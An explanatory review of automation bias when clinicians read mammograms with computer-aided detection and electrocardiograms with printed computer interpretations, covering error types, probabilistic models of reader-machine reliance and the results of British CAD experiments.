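# Automation bias when computer advice is wrong in mammography and electrocardiogram reading

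## How computers advise on mammograms and electrocardiograms, and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of fully examining the evidence oneself. In medicine it can arise whenever a computer offers an opinion on a test that a clinician must also judge. Software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening, since the late 1990s. Electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, have printed diagnoses for longer. Both kinds of advice are sometimes wrong, and a clinician who misses the error passes it on to the patient.

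The software can leave a mammogram unmarked even when a cancer is visible on it. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, reports an experiment in which British clinicians read such mammograms. Clinicians working without the software called the woman back in 54% of readings. A comparable group, who saw the software's output with no marks on it, did so in 33%.

The computer can also report a disease that is not there when it reads an electrocardiogram. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a tracing from Swedish primary care that the computer labelled "atrial fibrillation". In that disorder, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting, and the risk of stroke rises. Doctors commonly prescribe anticoagulants for it, which hinder clotting and can cause bleeding.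 This patient had a different rhythm. The tracing showed small waves before most beats, which would be absent in atrial fibrillation, and a few premature beats had made the rhythm irregular. Across the health centres in the study, doctors started 12 patients on anticoagulants because of false labels of atrial fibrillation or of atrial flutter, a related disorder.

### Screening mammograms and computer-aided detection

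A standard screening mammogram consists of four images, two views of each breast. The clinician who interprets them, called the reader, searches for masses, specks of calcium, and tissue that looks distorted or differs from the other breast. The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

In the United States a single radiologist normally makes this decision and records it as a BI-RADS category, a standard score from 0 to 5. A 0 means the radiologist wants more images, 1 is negative, 2 is benign, 3 is probably benign, 4 is suspicious and 5 is highly suspicious. Much of Europe uses two readers. In Britain the final decision often comes from a group discussion (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005, *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*), and some of the readers are trained radiographers.

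Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader correctly calls normal. The counts below are illustrative round numbers, close to the US rates in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

| | Cancer diagnosed within a year | No cancer | Total |
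|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 43 | 895 | 938 |
| Passed as normal | 7 | 9,055 | 9,062 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity here is 43 out of 50, or 86%, and specificity is 9,055 out of 9,950, or 91%. Fewer than one in twenty of the recalled women has cancer. The seven women in the lower left cell get a normal result but have interval cancers, which are cancers that come to light after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Some interval cancers leave no sign on the earlier images, so not every one is a reader's mistake.

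A reader can miss a sign of cancer on a mammogram because their eyes never settle on it, or can see it and judge it harmless. Developers built computer-aided detection (CAD) to address the first kind of error. The software analyses a digitised mammogram and places small marks, called prompts, on areas that might be cancer. The reader is meant to interpret the mammogram as usual first, then call up the prompts, check whether any of them falls on something overlooked, and revise the first assessment if necessary. The reader still decides what each marked feature is.

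The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the M1000 ImageChecker, made by the Californian company R2 Technology, for use after the radiologist's initial reading of a mammogram. According to the entry in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, the device then draws the radiologist's attention to regions of the image, with the aim of "minimizing observational oversights". Under the label, the lack of a prompt was no reason to drop a finding that the radiologist would otherwise have followed up.

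False-negative advice fails to flag disease that is present. CAD can give it by leaving the mammogram blank or by placing prompts only in the wrong places. False-positive advice flags disease that is absent, and older CAD gave a lot of it. The machine's sensitivity is the share of cancers that it prompts in the right place, and its specificity is the share of normal cases on which it places no prompt. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites a sensitivity of around 90% for ImageChecker, with about two prompts per case. In the test sets of a British trial, ImageChecker's specificity was between 23% and 41%, so most normal mammograms carried at least one prompt.

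Cancer is rare in real screening, so false marks far outnumber true ones. Lehman and colleagues estimated that if CAD found one additional cancer in every 1,000 women, the most optimistic assumption, it would also put between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. Radiologists dismiss nearly all of these, and *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which they rejected 97.4%. With experience, they learn that a mark means little. Mammograms without marks are rarer, and readers can come to treat them as more informative, which is hard to reconcile with the warning on the label.

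CAD use in the United States grew quickly after a slow start. The FDA approved ImageChecker on 26 June 1998, but by 2001 radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. The timing suggests that the higher payment drove much of this growth, especially as there was little evidence that CAD improved accuracy. Lehman and colleagues call that evidence sparse, found no gain in their own data, and put the yearly cost of CAD at over $400 million. In the registries they studied, digital mammograms read with CAD rose from 5% of all screening mammograms in 2003 to 83% in 2012, although part of that rise reflects the move from film to digital images. In 2020 the FDA placed the device in a lower risk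 class.

### What newer mammography AI shows the reader

Newer systems use deep learning. Developers train a neural network on many images and it learns which patterns are useful, whereas developers of older CAD largely specified the features in advance. The more obvious change for the reader is on the screen, where older CAD marks a place and many newer systems also attach a number to it.

The approved system in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, for example, gives each region a suspicion score from 1 to 100. Another commercial tool, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, outlines only suspicious regions that score 10 or more. On one normal mammogram, it outlined two regions with scores of 35 and a third with a score of 10. If the third region had scored 9, the reader would have seen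 no mark there, as with an unmarked area in older CAD. The chosen cut-off determines how often the reader sees an image with no marks.

Some systems also reduce the whole examination to one score. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a South Korean product, draws a heat map of possible lesions and scores each breast, and *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* used the higher of the two scores as the woman's risk score. The system in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* uses a scale on which 1 to 7 is low risk, 8 and 9 are intermediate and 10 is high. Experimenters have also given readers a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI, although readers normally choose this category themselves.

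Older CAD was not supposed to classify findings, so a reader who was reassured by an unmarked mammogram was drawing their own conclusion. With these newer formats, the reassurance can come from the software itself, since a whole-examination score of 2 is an explicit estimate that cancer is unlikely. That estimate can be wrong. Of the 46 interval cancers in the tomosynthesis study, 19 had received a score in the low-risk band. Radiologists who reviewed those 19 screening examinations classed 12 as true negatives, so in most of these cases even a sceptical reader would have found nothing to contradict the score. The other seven showed at least minimal signs.

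### How an electrocardiogram turns into a printed diagnosis

An electrocardiogram records the small voltages that the heart produces at the skin. Electrodes on the limbs and chest supply 12 standard channels, or leads, that each show the heart's activity from a different angle. Lead I, for instance, is the difference in voltage between the left arm and the right arm. A resting recording usually lasts ten seconds. A normal beat begins with a low, rounded P wave as the upper chambers activate. A sharp spike, the QRS complex, follows as the lower chambers activate, and the beat ends with a T wave as the lower chambers recover.

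Researchers first reported computer interpretation of electrocardiograms in 1960, according to a Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021). Conventional programs follow rules. They locate the start and end of each wave, measure the waves and the intervals between them, and compare the results with a list of diagnostic criteria. When the measurements meet the criteria for a diagnosis, the electrocardiograph prints the corresponding statement, called the computer interpretation, with the tracing.

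A program's diagnosis depends on its measurements. In complete heart block, for example, the signal from the heart's upper chambers no longer reaches the lower ones. To detect it, a program must find the P waves and the QRS complexes, time both series and establish that the two are independent. Katoh and colleagues describe a 50-year-old woman with dizziness and a heart rate of 35 beats a minute. Her tracing showed complete block, but the machine printed "first degree" block, a much milder condition. She later received a permanent pacemaker. The task force suspects that the program failed to properly recognise the P waves, which are small and sometimes flat, and can be difficult even for experts.

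Manufacturers do not publish their full methods, but Lindow and colleagues think programs probably detect atrial fibrillation from uneven spacing between beats together with P waves that are missing, or multiple and irregular. If so, a program could wrongly report atrial fibrillation in a patient with premature beats and faint P waves. Movement can also cause errors. In one of the Swedish tracings, the program labelled the jitter from a patient's moving leg as atrial flutter. A careful reader could have spotted the mistake because the jitter was absent from lead I, which does not involve the legs.

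Katoh and colleagues suggest that developers draw certain criteria broadly for fear of missing something serious, so some false alarms are probably by design. At an employment check-up, the computer labelled a healthy 37-year-old man's tracing "acute myocardial infarction" (a heart attack), although he had no symptoms and the pattern was probably a harmless variant. Reported error rates vary widely with the patients and with what counts as an error. The task force found an inappropriate diagnosis in 2.2% of 50,000 check-up tracings, while *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) cites a 2025 study that reported 39%.

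With electrocardiograms, the clinician usually sees the computer's conclusion before or together with the evidence for it, because the same machine makes and interprets the recording and puts the text and the tracing on one page. This is practical because the text saves time and many of the people who use it are not heart specialists. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz describe the common arrangement as a rule-based interpretation followed by a clinician's "overread", or check. The FDA laid down the opposite order for CAD, so a mammogram reader who follows the instructions has an independent opinion before any prompt appears. An electrocardiogram reader has to deliberately ignore the text to form one. Deep-learning networks that learn from the raw waveform are also being introduced, but they do not by themselves change the order in which the clinician sees the interpretation and the tracing.

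### Errors of omission and commission

An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a reader misses a visible cancer on a mammogram the computer did not mark. An error of commission is acting on wrong machine advice, such as prescribing an anticoagulant to a patient whose only sign of atrial fibrillation is the computer's printed label. Mammography can also lead to errors of commission, when a false prompt results in a needless recall, and electrocardiography can lead to errors of omission, when a false "normal" leaves a patient untreated. Katoh and colleagues know of several people whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for years after a computer read their rhythm as normal.

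The concept comes from aviation. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues introduced the phrase "automation bias" in a 1998 study of pilots in simulated flight and divided the pilots' errors in this way. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues told students that the automated aid could make mistakes and that the other instruments were completely reliable, but many still followed the aid when it was wrong.

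A mistake that coincides with wrong advice does not prove automation bias, because the clinician might have made it anyway. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues use the term for situations in which people make more errors with the machine's help than without it. To show this, researchers need to compare aided readings with unaided ones, made without seeing the computer's output. The comparison matters because people and software tend to fail on the same cases. In the British trial data, readers working without CAD were already more likely to misjudge the cases that CAD got wrong. The Swedish records offer no such comparison. Lindow and colleagues remark that several of the false labels were hard to detect, and some of the doctors might have diagnosed atrial fibrillation from the tracing alone.

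Experiments can make the comparison, but they need many more machine errors than a clinic would see in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore assemble enriched test sets, which contain far more disease, or far more machine errors, than ordinary practice. The British experiment with unmarked cancers used 60 cases, of which 30 contained cancer, and CAD had missed 20 of those cancer cases. Such a set can reveal an effect that would not show up in routine data, but it cannot show how often the effect occurs in a real screening programme.

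The explanation for automation bias from aviation is complacency, which means that people watch less closely when a machine is also watching. Alberdi and colleagues considered this plausible, but in 2005 reported no evidence of it in their own studies. Instead, researchers who sat with British readers saw them use prompts to settle doubts about features they had already noticed. One reader said of a difficult case that without the prompt she would probably let it go, but with it she would probably recall the patient. Others took a missing prompt as evidence against recall. In both situations, the reader had looked properly and then used a detection aid as a second opinion.

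Prompts may also influence a reader before they appear. A reader who expects them may hold back on a doubtful feature at the first look and wait to see whether it is prompted. If the software marks nothing, the preliminary "no recall" stands. That reader has followed the prescribed order and has never overturned a decision because a prompt was missing, but might have recalled the same woman without the computer.

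## When following the computer should help and when it should cost

Readers who wait for the prompts may miss some cancers they would otherwise have found, but the prompts may also help them find others they would have overlooked. Whether screening improves depends on how often each happens and on which cancers the software misses.

### The reader and the machine as one system

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, approached CAD as reliability engineers, treating the reader and the software as two parts of one system whose output is the decision to recall or not. Their analysis covers women who have cancer, so a failure is a missed recall. The reader makes the recall decision, so the system fails exactly when the reader does. The key quantity for judging the software is therefore how often the reader fails when the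 software has failed.

Their first model follows the instructions for CAD. Reader and machine search the mammogram separately, and the reader then judges every feature that either has picked out. A cancer goes unnoticed only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the reader and the machine tend to miss the same cancers. Suppose that, out of 100 cancers, a reader working alone misses 20 and the machine misses 10. If the misses are independent, both miss only 2 cancers, and the machine catches 18 of the reader's 20 misses. If the machine's 10 misses are all among the reader's 20, it catches only 10 of them.

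In the British trial, most of CAD's correct marks fell on cancers that readers usually found without it. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial's data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, classing a cancer as difficult if at least half of the readers missed it unaided. CAD correctly marked 82% of the 45 easy cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones.

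The first model also assumes that prompts leave the reader's own searching and judging unchanged, which Strigini and colleagues doubted. Their second model drops the assumption (the vertical bar means "given that"):

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(reader fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

They illustrated it with invented numbers of a realistic size.

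| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers in screening | 90% | 10% |
| Machine misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses, given that the machine succeeded | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses, given that the machine failed | 18% | 90% |

With these numbers, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Nine in ten cancers are easy, but if the machine missed only a tenth as many of those, the reader would still miss 18.7% of all cancers, because the reader finds easy cancers almost as often without a mark as with one. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower the figure to 17.1%. Even with a perfect machine, the reader would miss 16.6%, because readers sometimes dismiss correctly marked cancers.

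The last two rows of the table do not measure automation bias, because the table has no unaided readings for comparison. Over all cancers in the example, the reader misses 46% of those that the machine missed and 16% of those that it marked. Part of that gap arises because the machine's failures include more of the difficult cancers. Strigini and colleagues warn that even a single column may mix easier cases, on which reader and machine both succeed, with harder ones, on which both fail.

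### What the gains have to outweigh

Let p be the machine's sensitivity. Let g be the rise in the reader's sensitivity, compared with unaided reading, on the cancers that the machine marks, and let h be the fall on the cancers that it misses. A share p of all cancers gains g and the remaining share, 1 − p, loses h, so

change in reader sensitivity = p × g − (1 − p) × h

The reader breaks even when g = h × (1 − p) / p.

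An h of 0.18 is roughly the average loss over the 20 cancers that CAD missed in Alberdi and colleagues' British experiment. With that h and a p of 0.9, the machine marks 900 of 1,000 cancers and misses 100. The reader loses 18 of those 100 and must gain more than 18 among the 900, so g has to exceed 0.02. If p is 0.7, the reader loses 54 of 300 and must make them up among the other 700. That takes a g of about 0.08, almost four times as high, although the machine's sensitivity has fallen by less than a quarter.

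A gain of 0.08 may not be possible, because the reader cannot gain more on marked cancers than the share they would have missed unaided. In the British trial, most readers already recalled about 90% of the easy cancers without CAD, which leaves a gain of at most about 0.10 on those cancers. The gain g could also be negative. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe how a reader can discount a correct mark because it sits in a cluster of obviously false ones, and then dismiss a cancer they might have recalled unaided.

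The formula treats g and h as fixed, although readers may become less attentive as the machine improves. Strigini and colleagues thought this might happen slowly, because readers rarely see the failures from which they could learn how reliable the machine is. With 5 cancers per 1,000 women and a machine that misses one in ten, a reader would see a cancer the machine had missed about once in 2,000 mammograms, and might not recognise it. The formula also leaves out false recalls, so a positive result from the formula is not enough to show that the aid is worthwhile.

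### Why trusting an unmarked mammogram can be reasonable

Of 1,000 women at screening, suppose that 5 have cancer. Suppose also that CAD leaves one cancer in ten unmarked, along with 27% of normal mammograms, which was the figure for ImageChecker in the British experiment. Bayes' rule then gives the risk for a woman whose mammogram has no marks:

P(cancer | no mark) = (0.005 × 0.10) / (0.005 × 0.10 + 0.995 × 0.27) ≈ 0.0019

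The risk of cancer is about 1.9 per 1,000 for a blank mammogram and 6.2 per 1,000 for a marked one, compared with 5 per 1,000 before anyone saw the software's output. A mark raises the estimated risk only slightly, but the absence of marks cuts it by more than half, so readers are right to treat a blank mammogram as informative. The true figure for a blank mammogram would be even lower, because some of the cancers CAD misses are on mammograms it marked in the wrong place.

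The same trust is much more costly in an enriched test set. In the British experiment, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases contained cancer.

Even in ordinary screening, the low average risk among women whose mammograms the software left unmarked is a poor reason to search less carefully. That average doesn't take into account what the reader can see on a particular woman's mammogram. Suppose it shows a feature 50 times as common in women with cancer as in women without. If her risk was 5 per 1,000 beforehand, it rises to about 20%. If it was 1.9 per 1,000, it still rises to about 8.5%, nearly twice the share of cancers among the recalled women in the earlier illustrative table. She should be recalled with or without a mark, but the reader will find the feature only by looking. A missing mark can reasonably tip the decision only when the feature is doubtful.

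Even then, this calculation probably gives the missing mark too much weight, because it assumes that the software's misses among women with cancer are unrelated to how the cancer looks. If the software tends to miss faint cancers, the lack of a mark on a faint feature is weaker evidence that the feature is harmless. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study people who overlook this kind of dependence, an error known as correlation neglect. In one of their examples, a person and an AI each flag 70% of patients with a disease and 1% of those without it, and one patient in 1,000 has the disease. A patient with one flag has a 6.5% chance of disease. With two flags, the chance is 83% if the two opinions rest on separate evidence, but the second flag adds nothing if both rest on exactly the same evidence.

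In their framework, the effect of AI assistance equals the value of the new information the AI provides minus a penalty for using it badly. When an expert and an AI study the same X-ray, the AI may add little new information, so the penalty can exceed its value even if the AI is accurate. For example, a mammogram reader who is inclined to dismiss a feature and then sees that the computer hasn't marked it may treat this as an independent second opinion, even though both judgments rely on much of the same information.

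### Two routes to a missed cancer

A reader can miss a visible cancer that the software left unmarked in two ways. The reader may stop searching too soon and never look at the right place, or may see the cancer and dismiss it because it has no mark. Alberdi and colleagues divide these dismissals into two kinds. Some readers decide to recall the patient, then reverse that decision when no mark appears. Others, like the reader who waits for the prompts, require stronger evidence from the start.

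The Bayes calculation gives more support for dismissing a doubtful feature than for stopping the search. A reader who dismisses a feature has at least weighed it, perhaps correctly, while one who stops searching gives up the chance to find evidence that could outweigh the missing computer mark.

Researchers cannot tell the two routes apart from recall decisions alone, because both end with a woman who is not recalled. A miss can also be hidden when a woman with cancer is recalled for a feature that is not the cancer. Alberdi and colleagues report in their handbook chapter that this happened in about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer in the British trial. To learn which features the reader noticed and how suspicious each one seemed, researchers can ask the reader to mark and rate features before the prompts appear and again afterwards. If the cancer is on neither list, the reader probably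 never found it, although they may have seen it and rejected it too quickly to record it. If it is on the first list and its rating then drops, the likely reason is that the computer did not mark it.

Such a record still does not reveal when a reader is waiting for the computer's advice, because that reader's first rating is already too low. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes more generally that reliance cannot be inferred when the first decision already agrees with the advice. Detecting this waiting requires unaided readings of the same mammograms, in which readers would note the same cancer but rate it as more suspicious. Eye tracking can also show where the reader looked, and experimenters have used it with newer AI.

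A third explanation, which doesn't involve reliance on the computer, is that checking many false prompts takes time and attention, so a tired or hurried reader may search less thoroughly. This would also harm performance on correctly marked cancers, so researchers should look at those too. The right remedy depends on the cause. Requiring readers to commit to a decision before seeing the prompts would make it harder for them to reverse it, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that this rule does not address a raised threshold. Committing first also adds work, which could even shorten the search.

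### When reliance is rational, and for whom

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, acting on a warning, from reliance, taking no action because there is no warning. Neither is a mistake in itself. How much evidence someone should need before deciding that a danger is present depends on how likely the danger is and how serious each of the two possible errors would be. When a reliable aid gives no warning, the danger is less likely, so this threshold should rise. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) and Meyer and Kuchar's *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) both set out this rule. With the CAD figures used above, the evidence needed for a recall should be 2.7 times as strong as without CAD when there is no mark (0.27 divided by 0.10), and about 0.8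 times as strong when there is one.

Screening programmes can follow up only a limited number of women, so if prompts add recalls, Alberdi and colleagues consider it reasonable for readers to become stricter about unmarked features. They might then miss a few cancers they would have found without the computer, but still miss fewer in total. On this view, readers who follow an instruction to ignore the absence of a mark make worse decisions on average than readers who give it the right weight.

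However, deciding how much weight to give the aid is difficult, and the benefit of getting it right is often small. Meyer and Kuchar measure how well a person or an aid separates danger from background noise, on a scale where 0 is guessing. If a person and an aid both score 1, the person can reach about 1.3 at best with the aid's help. An aid that scores 0.5 raises the same person only to 1.08, and a person who trusts it too much can end up below 1. These gains are best cases because they assume that the person and the aid have separate information.

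People also seem to be poor at choosing how much weight to give an aid. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, gave students a simulated production task with a warning light of varying quality. The students partly adjusted to its quality but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout, especially when the warning was integrated with the information they had to judge. Across several such experiments, Meyer and Kuchar found that people generally gave good aids too little weight and poor ones too much. The participants were not radiologists, but the results give reason to doubt that readers arrive at the best threshold by habit.

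Even a reader who gives the computer's advice the right weight on average can miss more cancers of some types than they would alone. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cancers are of a common type, on which the machine's sensitivity is 0.95, and 200 are of a rarer type, on which it is 0.6. Let g be 0.03 and h be 0.18 for both. By the balance formula, readers using the computer find about 16 more of the common cancers and about 11 fewer of the rarer ones than they would alone. The total rises by about 5, but women with the rarer type are worse off. Alberdi and colleagues call this a transfer of risk between patients, and note that the patients put at greater risk could belong to a particular age or ethnic group.

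The British trial, which found no significant average effect of CAD on sensitivity, may contain an example. When Povyakalo and colleagues divided up the data, they found that CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers on easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most discriminating readers on difficult cancers by 14.5 points. The size of the drop is very uncertain because it is based on only six readers and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the pattern. A drop is still plausible, because when CAD fails to mark a cancer, it can only hurt readers who would have found that cancer unaided, and the best readers would have found the most.

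## Experiments with older mammography prompts

Researchers have had clinicians read the same mammograms with and without CAD to find out whether it helps them find more cancers than it makes them miss. The British trial of ImageChecker, reported in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005), was one of the largest of these experiments. It tested whether CAD made readers more accurate and whether a radiographer using it could replace a radiologist as the second reader.

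### A trial with no average effect

The trial had 50 readers: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Each read 180 cases twice, once with CAD and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had caught 40 of these cancers, and the other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists classed as missed at the earlier screen. In the CAD sessions, readers had the films on a viewer and the prompts on a paper printout, and were told to look at the films in the normal way first. They marked suspicious features on the paper, rated each one and decided whether to recall the woman.

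CAD made almost no difference on average. Readers recalled 75.3% of the cancers without it and 75.8% with it, and they cleared about 82% of the normal cases either way. Taylor and colleagues then designed a second set of 120 cases to favour CAD. Film readers had previously missed all 44 cancers in this set, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that CAD prompted. Among 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% with CAD, just short of statistical significance (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.3 to 6.4 percentage points). Taylor and colleagues suggested that CAD marked too many normal areas and too few subtle cancers, and that a prompt could not help a reader decide what a feature was.

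In 2005, Alberdi and colleagues tested a simpler possible explanation, that readers ignored the prompts, by dividing the trial's readings according to whether CAD had been right.

| Readers' errors in the Taylor trial | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that CAD marked correctly: not recalled | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancers that CAD missed: not recalled | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Normal cases with no marks: recalled | 15.5% | 9.7% |
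| Normal cases with marks: recalled | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Readers did slightly better where CAD was right and slightly worse where it was wrong, but the only statistically significant change was that readers with CAD made fewer unnecessary recalls of women whose mammograms it had not marked. The clearest effect was therefore a benefit of trusting CAD when it marked nothing, which the designers of a tool for finding cancers probably did not anticipate.

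Alberdi and colleagues also examined the 422 of 2,988 pairs of readings in which a reader decided differently about the same cancer in the two sessions. When CAD had marked the cancer, 147 of the changes were for the better and 113 for the worse. When CAD had missed it, 73 were for the better and 89 for the worse. The difference between these two patterns was significant (p = 0.027), but the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value indicates because the test treats every pair as independent, and all the pairs come from the same 50 readers and 60 cancers. Experienced readers can also be inconsistent, as the 113 changes for the worse on correctly marked cancers show, so many of the changes in both directions may have had nothing to do with CAD.

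In the same counts, readers missed cancers in 741 readings without CAD, and CAD had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those. If readers had acted on every correct mark from CAD and still caught every cancer they had found without it, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points, but it rose by only about half a point.

### A test set full of missed cancers

The trial provided little evidence on unmarked cancers because each set of 60 cases contained only one or two. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases in 2004 from the files of ImageChecker's developers. Of its 30 cancers, CAD had correctly marked 10, marked 11 only in the wrong place and left nine unmarked. The researchers wanted readers to treat the set like the trial's sets, so they made it similar in size, included only a few more cancers and did not mention that CAD would perform much worse.

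Twenty readers from the trial read these cases with CAD. The experiment at first had no unaided group because it aimed only to estimate how often readers fail when CAD fails. The readers' sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% for CAD-assisted reading in the trial. To find out whether CAD or the cases themselves caused the lower sensitivity, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to interpret the same mammograms without CAD. Their sensitivity was 68%, significantly higher than the 52% with CAD.

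| Correct decisions | With CAD (20 readers) | Without CAD (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 correctly marked cancers | 81% | 90% |
| 11 wrongly marked cancers | 53% | 66% |
| 9 unmarked cancers | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for the unmarked cancers. It was statistically significant for both groups of cancers that CAD had missed, but not for those it had marked correctly. Taken at face value, the table suggests that a lack of CAD marks on a mammogram halves a reader's chance of recalling a woman who has cancer.

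However, some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers from the unaided group reviewed all 30 after being shown where each one was. Based on their comments, the researchers judged that six were probably invisible on a mammogram. CAD had left four of these unmarked and had wrongly marked the other two. With these six excluded, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it, which was still a significant difference. For the five remaining unmarked cancers, sensitivity was 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

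More seriously, the researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. They describe the groups as similar in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. All of the first group had used CAD in the trial, while only 11 of the second had taken part in it. The larger share of radiologists is no obvious reason for the CAD group to do worse, and radiologists and radiographers performed about equally well in the trial. The groups could still have differed in how readily they recalled women.

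The table shows some sign of this, because readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, including women whose cancers CAD had correctly marked. The odds of recall (recalls divided by non-recalls) allow a fairer comparison between rows that start from very different levels. Without the six doubtful cancers, the published percentages imply that the odds with CAD were 0.42 times the odds without it for unmarked cancers, 0.60 times for wrongly marked cancers and 0.47 times for correctly marked ones. For normal cases, they were 0.58 times with marks and 0.47 times without. The odds of recall were thus roughly halved in every group. The percentage-point drop was largest for unmarked cancers partly because unaided readers were almost evenly split on them, and a given proportional change in odds moves a percentage most when it starts near 50%.

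The first group may have been stricter, or using CAD may make readers stricter about everything, as it would if they were waiting for prompts before committing themselves. The second explanation would be an effect of CAD, but neither requires the missing mark itself to have changed anyone's mind. Putting the six doubtful cancers back lowers the ratio for unmarked cancers to 0.31, which is clearly different from the other ratios, but that difference depends heavily on four cancers that readers probably could not see.

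The mix of cases also limits how far the results apply to ordinary screening. Both groups read the same set, so the high share of cancers cannot by itself explain the difference between them. It could still affect the size of that difference, since radiologists judge images differently when disease is common. The readers with CAD had also learned in the trial that it caught most cancers, and nobody had warned them that it would now miss two in three. Only ten of them returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

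Alberdi and colleagues accept that the effect could be an artefact of the experiment and present it as a reason to investigate clinical practice. However, the artificial mix of cases may not have exaggerated it. In a laboratory task described in AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students searched images for a letter T among similar shapes. They were much less likely to find a target that the software had not marked, especially when 10% of the images contained a target rather than 50%. If radiologists behave like the students, a test set that is half cancers would understate the harm in screening, where cancer is rare.

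### Which readers lost, and on which cancers

Every reader in the Taylor trial read every case both with and without computer prompts, which avoids the problem of mismatched groups. The prompts made little difference on average. Povyakalo and colleagues used the trial's data to examine whether opposite effects on different readers and cancers had cancelled out.

Each cancer's difficulty score was the share of readers who missed it without CAD. Of the 60 cancers, 18 scored 0 because every reader recalled them. A reader's ability score was the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of normal cases they recalled, also without CAD. A reader who recalls 80% of cancers and 20% of normal cases scores 0.6, and one who recalls women at random scores 0. The trial's readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

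The researchers then fitted two regression models, one to the readings with CAD and one to those without. Each model estimates the chance that a reader of a given ability will recall a cancer of a given difficulty, so the difference between the estimates is the apparent effect of CAD for that combination. A plot of these differences showed gains in one region and losses in another. The researchers used the plot to choose cutoffs of 0.65 for ability and 0.5 for difficulty, then compared the raw readings in the resulting groups.

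With CAD, the 44 readers below the ability line recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 extra recalls in almost 2,000 readings. The six readers above the line recalled 14.5 points fewer of the difficult cancers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 missed recalls in only 89 readings. Without CAD, those six had got 36 of the 89 right.

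The confidence intervals do not account for how the researchers chose the groups, because an ordinary confidence interval assumes that they fixed the groups beforehand. The 50 readers and 60 cancers can be divided in many ways, and chance alone will make some of the resulting groups look different. Dividing them where the difference already looks large tends to exaggerate it.

Luck could also have put some readers in the top group. The ability scores came from the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, so a reader who had a good day without CAD was more likely to be placed in that group. Because of regression to the mean, that reader would probably do worse in the other session even if CAD had no effect. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the p-value for that correlation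 was 0.08, which does not rule out a relationship.

The evidence that missing prompts caused the loss is also incomplete. If they had, the loss should have been concentrated in the cancers that CAD missed. The researchers repeated the comparison separately for correctly and incorrectly prompted cancers and found no significant effect in either, although splitting the data left few readings. They found a significant fall of 0.12 on interval cancers. The largest loss in the models was on correctly marked cancers, at the very top of the ability range, where there was only one reader. Good readers may be distracted by prompts or discount correct ones, as well as being reassured when there are none.

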